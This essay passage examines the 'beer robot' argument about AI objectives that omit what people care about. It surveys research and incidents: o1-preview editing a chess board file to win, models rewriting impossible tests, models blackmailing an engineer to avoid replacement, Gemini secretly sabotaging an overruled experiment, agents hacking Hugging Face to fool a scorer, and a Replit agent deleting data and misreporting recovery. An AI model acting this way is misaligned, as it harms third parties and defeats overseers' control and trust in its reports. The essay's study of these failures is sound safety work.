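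*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to him, argues that the nanny resists correction because it does not treat its goal as something that could be mistaken, though it may readily revise its beliefs. Suppose the goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a pattern extracted from training data. When the programmers protest that nobody wants a drip, they tell the nanny something true about people but give it no evidence that the drip will fail to produce the pattern. Similarly, the beer robot would accept correction about whether the neighbour's fridge has any beer in it, but telling it that it was never meant to hit anyone would not correct any of its beliefs.

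If the makers write the robot's goal before it becomes clever, they can't simply tell it to do what its owner means, because it doesn't yet understand the phrase. They have to spell out what the phrase means, and any mistake they make will keep guiding the robot after it has become clever enough to notice. The robot could then explain the mistake but would have no reason to correct it, because the correction would be a loss by the mistaken standard.

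Loosemore has another argument that is harder to answer in this way. He argued that the dangerous machines in these stories all belong to one type of AI, which works from explicit goal statements and calculates expected utility, and that nobody had ever built a generally intelligent machine of that type. The alternative he described is a mind that balances many weak constraints against each other, with no single goal statement to go wrong. His working examples were the roughly seven billion people then alive. This is a fair warning against assuming that any intelligent machine must maximise expected utility. Still, a mind of the kind he described can do harm while understanding what others want, since some people rob their neighbours and seldom do so because they think the neighbours won't mind.

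### Could the robot think better of its goal?

People sometimes drop a goal after reflecting on it, and a robot with a broad understanding might do the same. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also step back from the task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept this only for instrumental intelligence. But the machines in the frightening stories also step back from their tasks. Russell's coffee robot realises that it can't fetch coffee if it's dead, which is a thought about itself and its off switch. Müller and Cannon ask why a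 robot that can realise this wouldn't go on to consider whether its goal was any good.

They illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. The program can apparently think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, yet it apparently cannot think that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Similarly, if the beer robot can think about the strength of the neighbour's grip but not about the neighbour's pain, the storyteller seems to have limited its thinking to suit the plot.

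Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a superintelligent Go program can consider every thought on the list, since by definition it can think whatever people can. It may still reject some of them. If its utility is the number of games it wins, then the statement "killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal" is false by that measure, and a more intelligent agent is better at rejecting false statements. The beer robot can likewise know all about the neighbour's pain and correctly conclude that the pain does not lower the plan's score.

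Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change such an agent's goal. To decide whether a new goal is better, the agent needs a standard, and until it switches, that standard is its old goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would normally be its current one. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip in reach unless it changes its goal, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

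As a human analogy, Häggström suggests a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose. The case is very close to that of the beer robot, and nobody supposes that the addict misunderstands what his mother wants.

Häggström admits that his reasoning fails if three things are all true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that knows them is bound to act on them. He calls this a tall order and doubts it, but does not rule it out. The third condition is the missing premise again, that knowing leads to acting, applied to right and wrong instead of to the owner's wishes. Müller and Cannon point out that Kant thought moral insight brought the motivation to act on it and that Hume disagreed. They ask anyone who assumes a superintelligence would have the insight without the motivation to justify that assumption. With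 a robot, though, somebody has to build the link between judging a plan wrong and dropping it, and might leave it out or build it badly.

Müller and Cannon attack an argument about human extinction. They grant that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do significant damage if people designed it badly. The beer robot is such a machine, so their argument does not rule it out.

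### Learning what counts as a beer

All of this assumes that the robot has a definite goal by which to judge its plans. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that anyone could simply install one. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold a sheet of paper, or ordinary clips once the machine has turned all the paper, and everybody who used it, into more clips. The beer robot's goal leaves similar questions about alcohol-free beer and bottles frozen solid. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine must learn its final goal.

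This leads to a puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. Learning needs a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by the standard of some further goal, then the further goal was the final one all along. If it has no standard, it is changing its goal at random. Petersen proposes that the machine adjust its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they cohere, with all of them open to revision.

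A machine that reasoned like this would treat its designers as earlier stages of its own project, much as it would treat its future copies as later stages. It would work out why they had wanted paperclips and aim to make useful ones. It would find no sharp line between its designers' goals and other people's, so it would look for a goal that fitted everyone's. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically become ethical at about 30%. He makes an exception for machines with goals simple enough to specify exactly, and thinks these would still mean serious trouble.

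Petersen explains well how a robot would learn what a beer is. It would have to learn what people do with beer, and it would then know that a bottle nobody may open is no use to its owner. That would rule out the perverse instantiation. The neighbour's broken arm, however, has no bearing on whether the thing in the owner's hand is a beer. A robot could understand the word perfectly and still care only about beer. The neighbour is protected only if people's intentions determine the robot's whole task, not just the meaning of "beer". Designers of assistance games build this in, whereas Petersen hopes that it would come about by itself.

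### Two robots in one story

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a reaction to the 2019 exchange, suggests that Russell's story seems so obvious because it switches between two robots. One is a "Javan Roomba", a simple machine with a cup holder on top. Its programmers have settled nearly everything in advance, including whose coffee it fetches, though they might leave it one or two details to learn, such as how close it must bring the cup. It might occasionally spill hot coffee on someone's ankle, but it cannot consider most alternatives.

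The other is a "Promethean Servant", which understands English and can take orders that nobody trained it for, such as going to ask Sandra whether the meeting is still on at two. When someone tells it to fetch the coffee, it has to work out that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills, go by way of Timbuktu, or download a picture of a cup instead. To accept the story, we have to believe that the Servant gets all of this right from general principles, and then decides from the same principles that the errand is a success even if somebody dies.

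Russell's mathematics fits the simple machine, for which killing a human is just Button A. But the words "fetch the coffee" make the audience think of the Servant, so they imagine a machine that understands the order like the Servant and carries it out like the Roomba. *Fetch The Coffee!* therefore calls the example an intuition pump, a thought experiment that makes a conclusion feel obvious whether or not it follows. It also defends LeCun better than he defended himself, by arguing that a generally intelligent machine might have some safeguards without anyone adding them, because principles that produced both its sensible behaviour and murderous behaviour would have to be strangely complicated.

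One reader replied that the Servant's real objective is to satisfy requests, and that fetching coffee is only a means to it. Such a machine might fetch coffee perfectly, and explain its plan beforehand to anyone who asked, while it used the basement to breed creatures that constantly made easy requests. The example is absurd, but it shows that good behaviour on an errand is weak evidence about the objective the errand serves. The reader also noted that a Roomba becomes dangerous too if its makers keep adding possible actions without checking them.

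The beer story needs a robot that combines the Servant's knowledge of the world with the Roomba's fixed objective. A Roomba could knock down a guest on the way from the fridge, but it could not discover that the neighbour has beer, let alone plan to take it. The Servant could plan the robbery but would not, because its whole purpose is to do what people ask, and it has worked out from the context what they are asking for. In the combined robot, the words "Get me a beer" start the errand, but the robot never uses its understanding of them.

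A hybrid of this kind is coherent, because the expected-utility formula doesn't limit how much the robot may know. It would be a strange thing to build on purpose, since anyone who had a machine that understood English would surely let it take instructions in English. But designers could build something close to it by accident if they took a Servant and trained it further with a reward for every beer delivered and no penalty for how it got the beer. The robot would understand its owner as well as before, but the training would favour whatever behaviour got the beer delivered. The two-robots criticism therefore makes the story less likely but not impossible, and shifts attention from the robot's intelligence to its training.

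### What language models know

Language models are the closest systems yet to the Servant. They take instructions in ordinary English, and anyone can ask them whether robbing a neighbour is an acceptable way to get a beer.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, asked questions of this sort on a large scale. They had a language model recall 824 films, television series, novels and science books in which a robot or an AI made an important decision. For each decision, the model described the situation and listed several possible actions, good and bad. This gave 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. The evaluation used 51 of the questions, with 264 answers, from six works including *The Terminator*, *2001* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three people judged whether each answer was desirable, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which they all agreed.

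Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers. Sermanet and colleagues also gave it various "constitutions", or lists of written rules, and asked whether each answer broke them. In a separate "adversary" test, they told the model to swap its understanding of good and bad.

| What made the judgement | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| The fictional machines' own decisions | 21.2% | Not applicable |
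| Random answers | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini without a constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini told to do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws, revised once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 generated rules, revised ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

One question put the model in the position of an AI that could turn all atoms, including people, into paperclips. Given a constitution of 32 rules drawn from science fiction, the model answered in favor of stopping to ask its creators and finding methods that hurt no one, and against carrying on regardless. Sermanet and colleagues also had a model classify why fictional machines make bad decisions. The most common reason, at 14.8%, was that the machines misinterpreted their orders. They conclude that this plot device no longer matches real AI. They argue that a machine that makes trivial mistakes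 about its orders may be powerful in some narrow field but is unlikely to be powerful in general. They call this the Paperclip Paradox and think it challenges the orthogonality thesis.

The results are good evidence that a capable machine would know what its owner meant, even though the test was rather easy. The model had to know the stories already to write the questions, and the main figures leave out every answer on which the three judges disagreed. The gain from adding a constitution also comes partly from the wording of the question, since it is easier to judge whether an answer breaks a rule than whether it is desirable. But today's models are considerably stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they can surely tell that fetching a beer doesn't justify breaking someone's arm.

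The study's result doesn't support a conclusion about the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about which goals a machine could have, and the model in this study only marked answers on a list. Choosing the decent option didn't require it to sacrifice any other goal. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser can know exactly what people would prefer and make paperclips anyway, so its behaviour doesn't come from misunderstanding an order.

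The adversary test supports the reply that knowing is not caring. When told to swap good and bad, the model without a constitution agreed with people only 23.3% of the time, far less often than it would have by guessing. To be wrong that reliably, it must have known what people thought and answered the opposite. The instruction changed only how it used that knowledge. The long list of rules largely prevented this. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, is hard to invert because applying it doesn't require a concept of good.

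Language models weaken the argument that a machine's goal must come before its understanding. Developers train them on text first, so the models already have a fair idea of what "don't hurt anyone" means before they are trained to follow orders. Developers can therefore use that understanding to shape what a model does, as they do when an AI model gives feedback based on written principles. Training can then aim at the missing premise, but we can tell whether it has succeeded only from the model's behaviour, not from its opinions.

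In 2019 LeCun could still object that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Agents built on language models now work in people's email and calendars, and the office tests described above show that they don't always ask when they should. A direct test of the missing premise would give the same model the same case twice, once as a question about what is acceptable and once as a job to finish. The 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, in which models knowingly broke a constraint, came close to this.

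## What real AI agents have done to finish a task

Nobody has built the beer robot, but since 2025 researchers have put language models in many similar situations. The model has a task to finish, the honest method is slow or blocked, and the person who gave the order would forbid the other available method. Because the model works as an agent, it can use the forbidden method as well as give an opinion of it.

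### Winning at chess

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told several language models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. As Morris reported in *Sore loser* (2025), the models played black and entered their moves by typing computer commands. They could also use these commands to change the files that ran the game.

The group ran hundreds of games with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, according to *Entries Tagged "chess"* on the computer security blog Schneier on Security. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only when the researchers prompted them to. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the pieces' positions, which forced Stockfish to resign.

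o1-preview's cheating against Stockfish is specification gaming, like handing over an empty bottle that a sensor counts as beer. The note is more revealing than the cheating, because o1-preview could only have written it if it knew the difference between winning and winning fairly. Its instructions didn't require a fair win, so it treated cheating as allowed. The cheating harmed nobody, though, and a model that played fairly was going to lose, because almost nothing beats Stockfish at chess.

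Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the chess test as a toy, and half of their own eight settings look more like office work. In one, a model must record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, and the honest total falls short of its quota. The model can reach the quota only by entering a sale that doesn't count, such as a colleague's. In another, the model sorts a user's email and finds a message suggesting that the user replace the model with a better assistant. The researchers measured how much more often the model hid this message than a similar one about a different assistant.

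Cheating on the sales task fell almost to zero when the instructions specifically forbade the trick, but it fell much less on programming tasks with a faulty test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people giving real orders would seldom know which trick to forbid, which is also the problem facing the owner of the beer-fetching robot.

Their result about training bears more directly on the beer robot. They compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded the model for reasoning its way to correct answers, a mild version of rewarding a robot for every beer it delivers. The later model in each pair cheated 32% to 170% more often. The cheating spread beyond the programming and mathematics that made up much of the training, but it increased much more on programming tasks, by about 300% on average compared with 43% on other tasks.

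### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks that could not be passed honestly. They took tasks with a written description and automatic tests, then changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to answer that 7 is not prime. They told the models to prioritise the description over the tests, so any model that passed had cheated.

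GPT-5 cheated on 76% of large software tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. A model could hardly pass the contradictory tests by accident, since no legitimate program satisfies both. On short problems with one wrong test, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

These rates come from tests with a strict instruction, which told the model not to shape its code to pass and to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Zhong and colleagues also tried looser instructions, which only told the model to follow the description and, in capital letters, not to change the tests. Yet changing the tests was the main way that Claude models cheated.

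Anthropic has since run similar tests on newer models. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and behaviour.) The table shows how often models cheated with and without a strict instruction not to.

| Impossible task | Model | Loose or no instruction | Strict instruction |
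|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Large software tasks, contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Programming problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Tasks on a computer screen (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
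| | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling models not to cheat nearly always reduced cheating, but it came close to ending it only once. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the screen tasks after being told not to, though that may be chance. The newer Claude model did better in every comparison. But the UK's AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

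For some models, permission to give up reduced cheating much more than a stricter ban did. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end a large task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved far less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that a way out helped models from OpenAI and xAI but not the others. Similarly, telling the robot it may come back without a beer might protect the neighbour better than trying to list every crime it must not commit.

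### Threatened with replacement

Cheating on a programming test hurts nobody directly, but in Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", a model could protect its position by harming a person. Researchers gave each model a role in an invented company and a goal to pursue. The model then received information that it was about to be shut down, and it had the means to blackmail an engineer to prevent this.

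Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose to blackmail an engineer in up to 96% of test runs. Models from other developers also chose blackmail. The threat resembles the beer robot's attack on an owner who reaches for the off switch. But the engineer was fictional, and the researchers had given the model the material for blackmail.

Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came mostly from the models' initial training on text, and that later training had failed to discourage it. Most of the later safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That was enough for a chatbot, but it did not necessarily teach a model to behave well when it could use tools.

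The company then trained a model on examples in which it had resisted similar temptations, but this lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When researchers rewrote those examples to include the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement, with much less data, from conversations in which the model advised a user facing a moral dilemma. So a robot might learn more from an explanation of why people don't rob their neighbours than from many examples of buying beer peacefully.

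Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. That is a large improvement, but the test had been public for some time. A Hacker News reader posting as TyrunDemeg101 pointed to a footnote in which Anthropic says that newer models' training data may have included information about the test. A model may therefore behave well only because it recognises the story.

The problem persists elsewhere. *TrustMI* (October 2026) tested six models with downloadable weights in a version of the scenario where the model had an explicit goal and faced replacement. Without any adjustment to the models, Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs, while the other five, including a smaller Qwen 3.5, never did. A zero from a weak model is hard to interpret because the model may have missed the opportunity.

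In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, a model working in an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, and only once, though many intervened openly without permission. These models gave up their task for the sake of something else, which is roughly the opposite of the beer robot's fault.

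In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors misleading figures that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder. In a different run of the same story, it warned the investors without the founder's knowledge. The same model could be too obedient or too independent. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so their counts show that these failures can happen but not how often they happen in normal use.

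### Passing the butter

Unlike the models above, the language models in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) controlled a physical robot. They were told to deliver butter, a task very close to fetching beer. The small wheeled robot ran on a base made by iRobot, the company behind the Roomba, and had a camera, a map and a tray but no arms. A model could drive it, take photographs and exchange messages with people.

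The researchers divided the job into parts, such as finding the packages by the door, working out which bag held the butter and waiting until the user had picked it up. They also tested a complete delivery. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37% and GPT-5 completed 30%, while people steering the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. Each model tried each task only five times, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the people is too large to be chance.

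The failures were not violent. When the user had moved from the place marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where the user had gone. The models waited for someone to take the butter in only 10% of trials, and people doing the same task waited in only 67%. Grok 4 once announced that the butter had arrived and returned to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better view of a grocery bag, then wrote "I'm lost!" and gave up.

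The robot also tried to drive down a flight of stairs, because the model did not realise that it had wheels. Telling the model about the wheels helped, but another time the robot approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the researchers, misjudged its movements and drove off the edge. Unlike the beer robot, which hurts somebody because it is good at planning, this robot put itself in danger while trying to be careful.

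Sharrock and colleagues also looked for something more sinister than incompetence. They made the models believe that the battery was running low and the charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, but it may not have understood that the document was confidential, so this too could have been incompetence.

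On this evidence, real fetching robots fail because they are incompetent, though the test could hardly have revealed the beer robot's kind of ruthlessness, since a robot without arms cannot take a bottle from anybody. GPT-5, which delivered butter so badly, also cheated on most of the large impossible programming tasks. It was much more capable with software, where it could find and use the forbidden way to finish. The models in the butter test are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably get lost less often. Sharrock and colleagues expect the stakes to rise once a model can complete such tasks reliably, because it will then need to share people's goals as well as find its way around.

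*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which Barez and his colleagues gave harmful orders to robots controlled by AI models. The robots refused plain commands such as "hit that person", but the team could get them to comply by presenting the request as fiction. The beer robot poses a different problem because its owner never asks for violence, but the two problems may share a remedy. Barez wants safety measures that work even when the model's judgement fails, including an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such a zone would stop the beer robot from seizing the neighbour's bottle, whatever its objective.

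### Agents at work

Accidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun them with a different instruction. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an application. By Lemkin's account, he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Deleting the data broke an explicit ban but brought the agent no closer to finishing the application, so the incident looks more like the robot on the stairs than the robot at the neighbour's door.

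Lynch and colleagues describe a case closer to the neighbour's. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools, had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program library. One of the library's maintainers rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent attacked him because he had something it needed, the power to accept its code. A hostile article is less harmful than what the neighbour suffers, but this one targeted a real person.

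Developers' own reports from 2026 describe actions of this kind as a known weakness. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview mentions "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", though the company did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. According to Anthropic's later system card, Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals".

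Measured rates of this behavior differ widely between tests and actual use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another digest of the Mythos Preview card, gives that model a destructive-action rate of 18% to 25%, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, in tests that supplied part of a coding session in advance. But when Anthropic monitored actual use, it found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. The tests are designed to tempt the model, unlike most ordinary work. A rate just under one in 10,000 would still mean nearly 10,000 cases in every hundred million responses, so a rare fault matters more in a widely used model than in one household robot.

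Anthropic has also reported that, in a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI used only for research. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet.

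To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI (2026) had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters that block such work in its public products. This was like switching off the beer robot's rule against force to test its strength, then sending it on an errand in a building its makers believed was empty. A public model with its safeguards on might have behaved differently, so the incident is weaker evidence of how agents handle ordinary users' tasks than the headlines suggested.

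Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the test's creators had suspected a few tasks were impossible, and that the models came to the same conclusion. OpenAI thought this had motivated the models to cheat. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22%. The agents also had far more time and computing power than OpenAI's customers get. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment". Persistence helps an agent complete hard tasks, but it can also keep the agent going until it reaches somebody else's computers.

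OpenAI first said that the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. A month later, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, disagreed. Forlini reports that they found the agents could already produce the required answers without solving the tasks properly, but expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

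In OpenAI's account, Hugging Face resembles the neighbour, because it had what the agents were sent to get. In the investigators' account, the agents were more like a robot that already has an empty bottle and breaks into an office to find out how its sensor recognises beer. In both accounts, the agents' only aim was to pass the test. This fits Hugging Face's finding, reported by Axios, that the only customer material the agents reached was a set of solutions to the test and a related one.

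*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. Their knowledge of what people meant did not protect Hugging Face, although such knowledge is supposed to stop a clever machine from harming the neighbour.

The damage Hugging Face had disclosed by late July was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets, and it had found no changes to its public models. But according to Forlini, OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that finish before anyone has the information to stop them. In this case the information existed, and OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

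Newspapers called the agents "rogue", but experts disagreed about whether the word was fair. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, though he did not mean that the models had developed malicious goals. He also doubted that they had simply done as they were told, because hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

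The two men mostly agree about what happened. Woodward is right that the agents never abandoned their task, and Hobbhahn is right that an order to do a task does not include every means of doing it. The beer robot's owner could also say that it did what it was told, but that would do little to reassure the neighbour. The exact wording of the prompt might settle how clearly OpenAI had ruled out such means, but, as Forlini points out, OpenAI's report does not include it.

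### Four smaller break-ins

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in security exercises built by an outside partner, again without the usual safeguards. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the exercise wrongly. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other case as serious.

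At first the company mostly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later changed its mind and said that the models themselves were reckless, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm, and biased in their reasoning, because they read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

Claude Mythos 5 had seen plenty of signs that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed the same results to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier part of the exercise, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy doing the job had been. In the usual account, the beer robot knows that the neighbour is real but gives the injury no weight. Mythos 5 seems to have reached the same result differently, as if the robot had persuaded itself that the neighbour was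 a dummy.

Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not reliably stop the models. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with such evidence, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model had stopped on its own after it identified its target as real, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

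Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but it hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this exercise.

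## From a violent errand to catastrophe: the argument and its premises

The break-ins did limited damage, and the beer robot does even less, since it injures one neighbour and then goes home. People who tell errand stories usually have a much larger conclusion in mind, that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world away from them. To get from the errand to that conclusion, they need five premises:

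1. Advanced AI systems will pursue objectives.
2. Those objectives will omit things that people care about.
3. When a capable system pursues such an objective, harmful plans will often score best.
4. The system will be able to carry out those plans and resist correction.
5. The harm will reach a catastrophic scale.

The beer story mainly supports premise 3, because its calculations show that violence can be the best plan for achieving the robot's objective. It assumes the first two premises, since the storyteller gives the robot an objective that leaves out the neighbour. It offers little support for premise 4, because the robot is only strong enough to overpower one person, and a few police officers could probably stop it. It doesn't support premise 5, because the robot's objective is to deliver one beer, and it stops once it has done so.

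Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, quotes a more careful version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, with six premises about the world by 2070. Carlsmith adds the premises that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. The errand argument needs similar premises, because a robot with a bad objective harms few people if it never leaves the laboratory. The beer robot itself would not stay in use for long, because it would rob somebody the first time it found the fridge empty, and its makers would recall it.

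### The robot that shoots at blue things

A thought experiment about another robot casts doubt on the claim that machines pursue objectives at all. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander describes a machine that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue enough. An onlooker would say its goal is to destroy blue objects. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* recounts how Alexander then considers holographic projectors and colour-reversing glasses, cases in which the robot does nothing to reduce the amount of blue. It shoots at a blue hologram and leaves the projector alone. Alexander concludes that the robot never had the goal, and calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

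A beer robot of this kind would drive to the fridge, grip whatever was on the middle shelf and drive back to the sofa. If the fridge were empty, it would close its gripper on air and return with nothing, so the neighbour would be in no danger.

One reply is to use a weaker definition of "goal". Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Attributing a goal usually helps when the system reaches the same state from many different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which aimed for checkmate in the sense that it chose moves that fitted a plan leading there,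 without having to desire anything.

By this standard, "minimises blue" is a poor description of Alexander's robot, because it stops predicting what the robot does once someone switches on a projector. A robot that turned its laser on the projector would fit the description much better. This suggests testing a machine by blocking its usual route to a result and seeing whether it finds another.

Recent agents pass that test, at least within a single task, as o1-preview's cheating at chess and the Hugging Face break-in showed. Crawford (2023), a sceptic about AI takeover, granted that ChatGPT had no goals in this sense but correctly expected companies to build systems that did, because such systems would be so valuable.

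The expected-utility calculation, however, assumes much more, namely that an agent scores outcomes in the same way from one situation to the next. Thorstad notes that artificial agents may not fit this model. Real models behave inconsistently. It is hard to name a single goal that explains why GPT-5.5 misled the investors in one run of Lynch and colleagues' simulation and warned them in another.

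So the first premise is true in the modest sense that agents pursue their current task, sometimes with alarming resourcefulness. This is enough for the beer errand, which lasts ten minutes. A takeover that needed months of preparation would require an objective that lasted from one task to the next, or many agents that happened to share one. The chess games and break-ins are not evidence of either.

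### Goals that nobody wrote down

In the older stories, somebody words a wish badly and a power grants it literally. An obvious objection to the second premise is that developers no longer write objectives like those wishes. They train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, which shows how much people care about their neighbours, so the model can learn what a badly worded wish leaves out.

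Karnofsky answers that training can produce a bad goal even when no instruction is badly worded. He assumes that developers train AI by trial and error, rewarding what looks like success, and that they take no special precautions. For example, he imagines that he was wrong in an essay he once wrote arguing that relations between men and women were bad before agriculture. An AI in training gives him the right answer, with good evidence, but he feels defensive and gives it a low rating. When the AI then tells him what he already believes, he rates it more highly.

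Two rules would fit most of the judge's marks. One is to answer honestly, and the other is to say whatever he will accept. They do equally well when the judge is right, but the second does better when he is wrong, so training favours it over time. Karnofsky considers having a panel check every hundredth answer, but objects that this would train the system to satisfy the panel.

The same thing could happen to a beer robot whose owner rates it after every errand. The owner gives full marks for a beer from the shop, and also for one taken by force from a neighbour who keeps quiet. If the neighbour complains, the owner gives a bad mark. These ratings discourage robbery, but they discourage reported robberies more than unreported ones.

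Karnofsky gives his own errand example, in which a user tells a digital assistant, "Please buy me a great TV for a great price." The assistant can use a web browser and make limited payments from the user's bank account. It could lie to sellers or exploit a security flaw to get the price down. He concedes that this would not go on for long, because the company would notice the deceptive emails and stop them. He worries that the company would stop only the behaviour it could detect, and that training would reward whatever remained.

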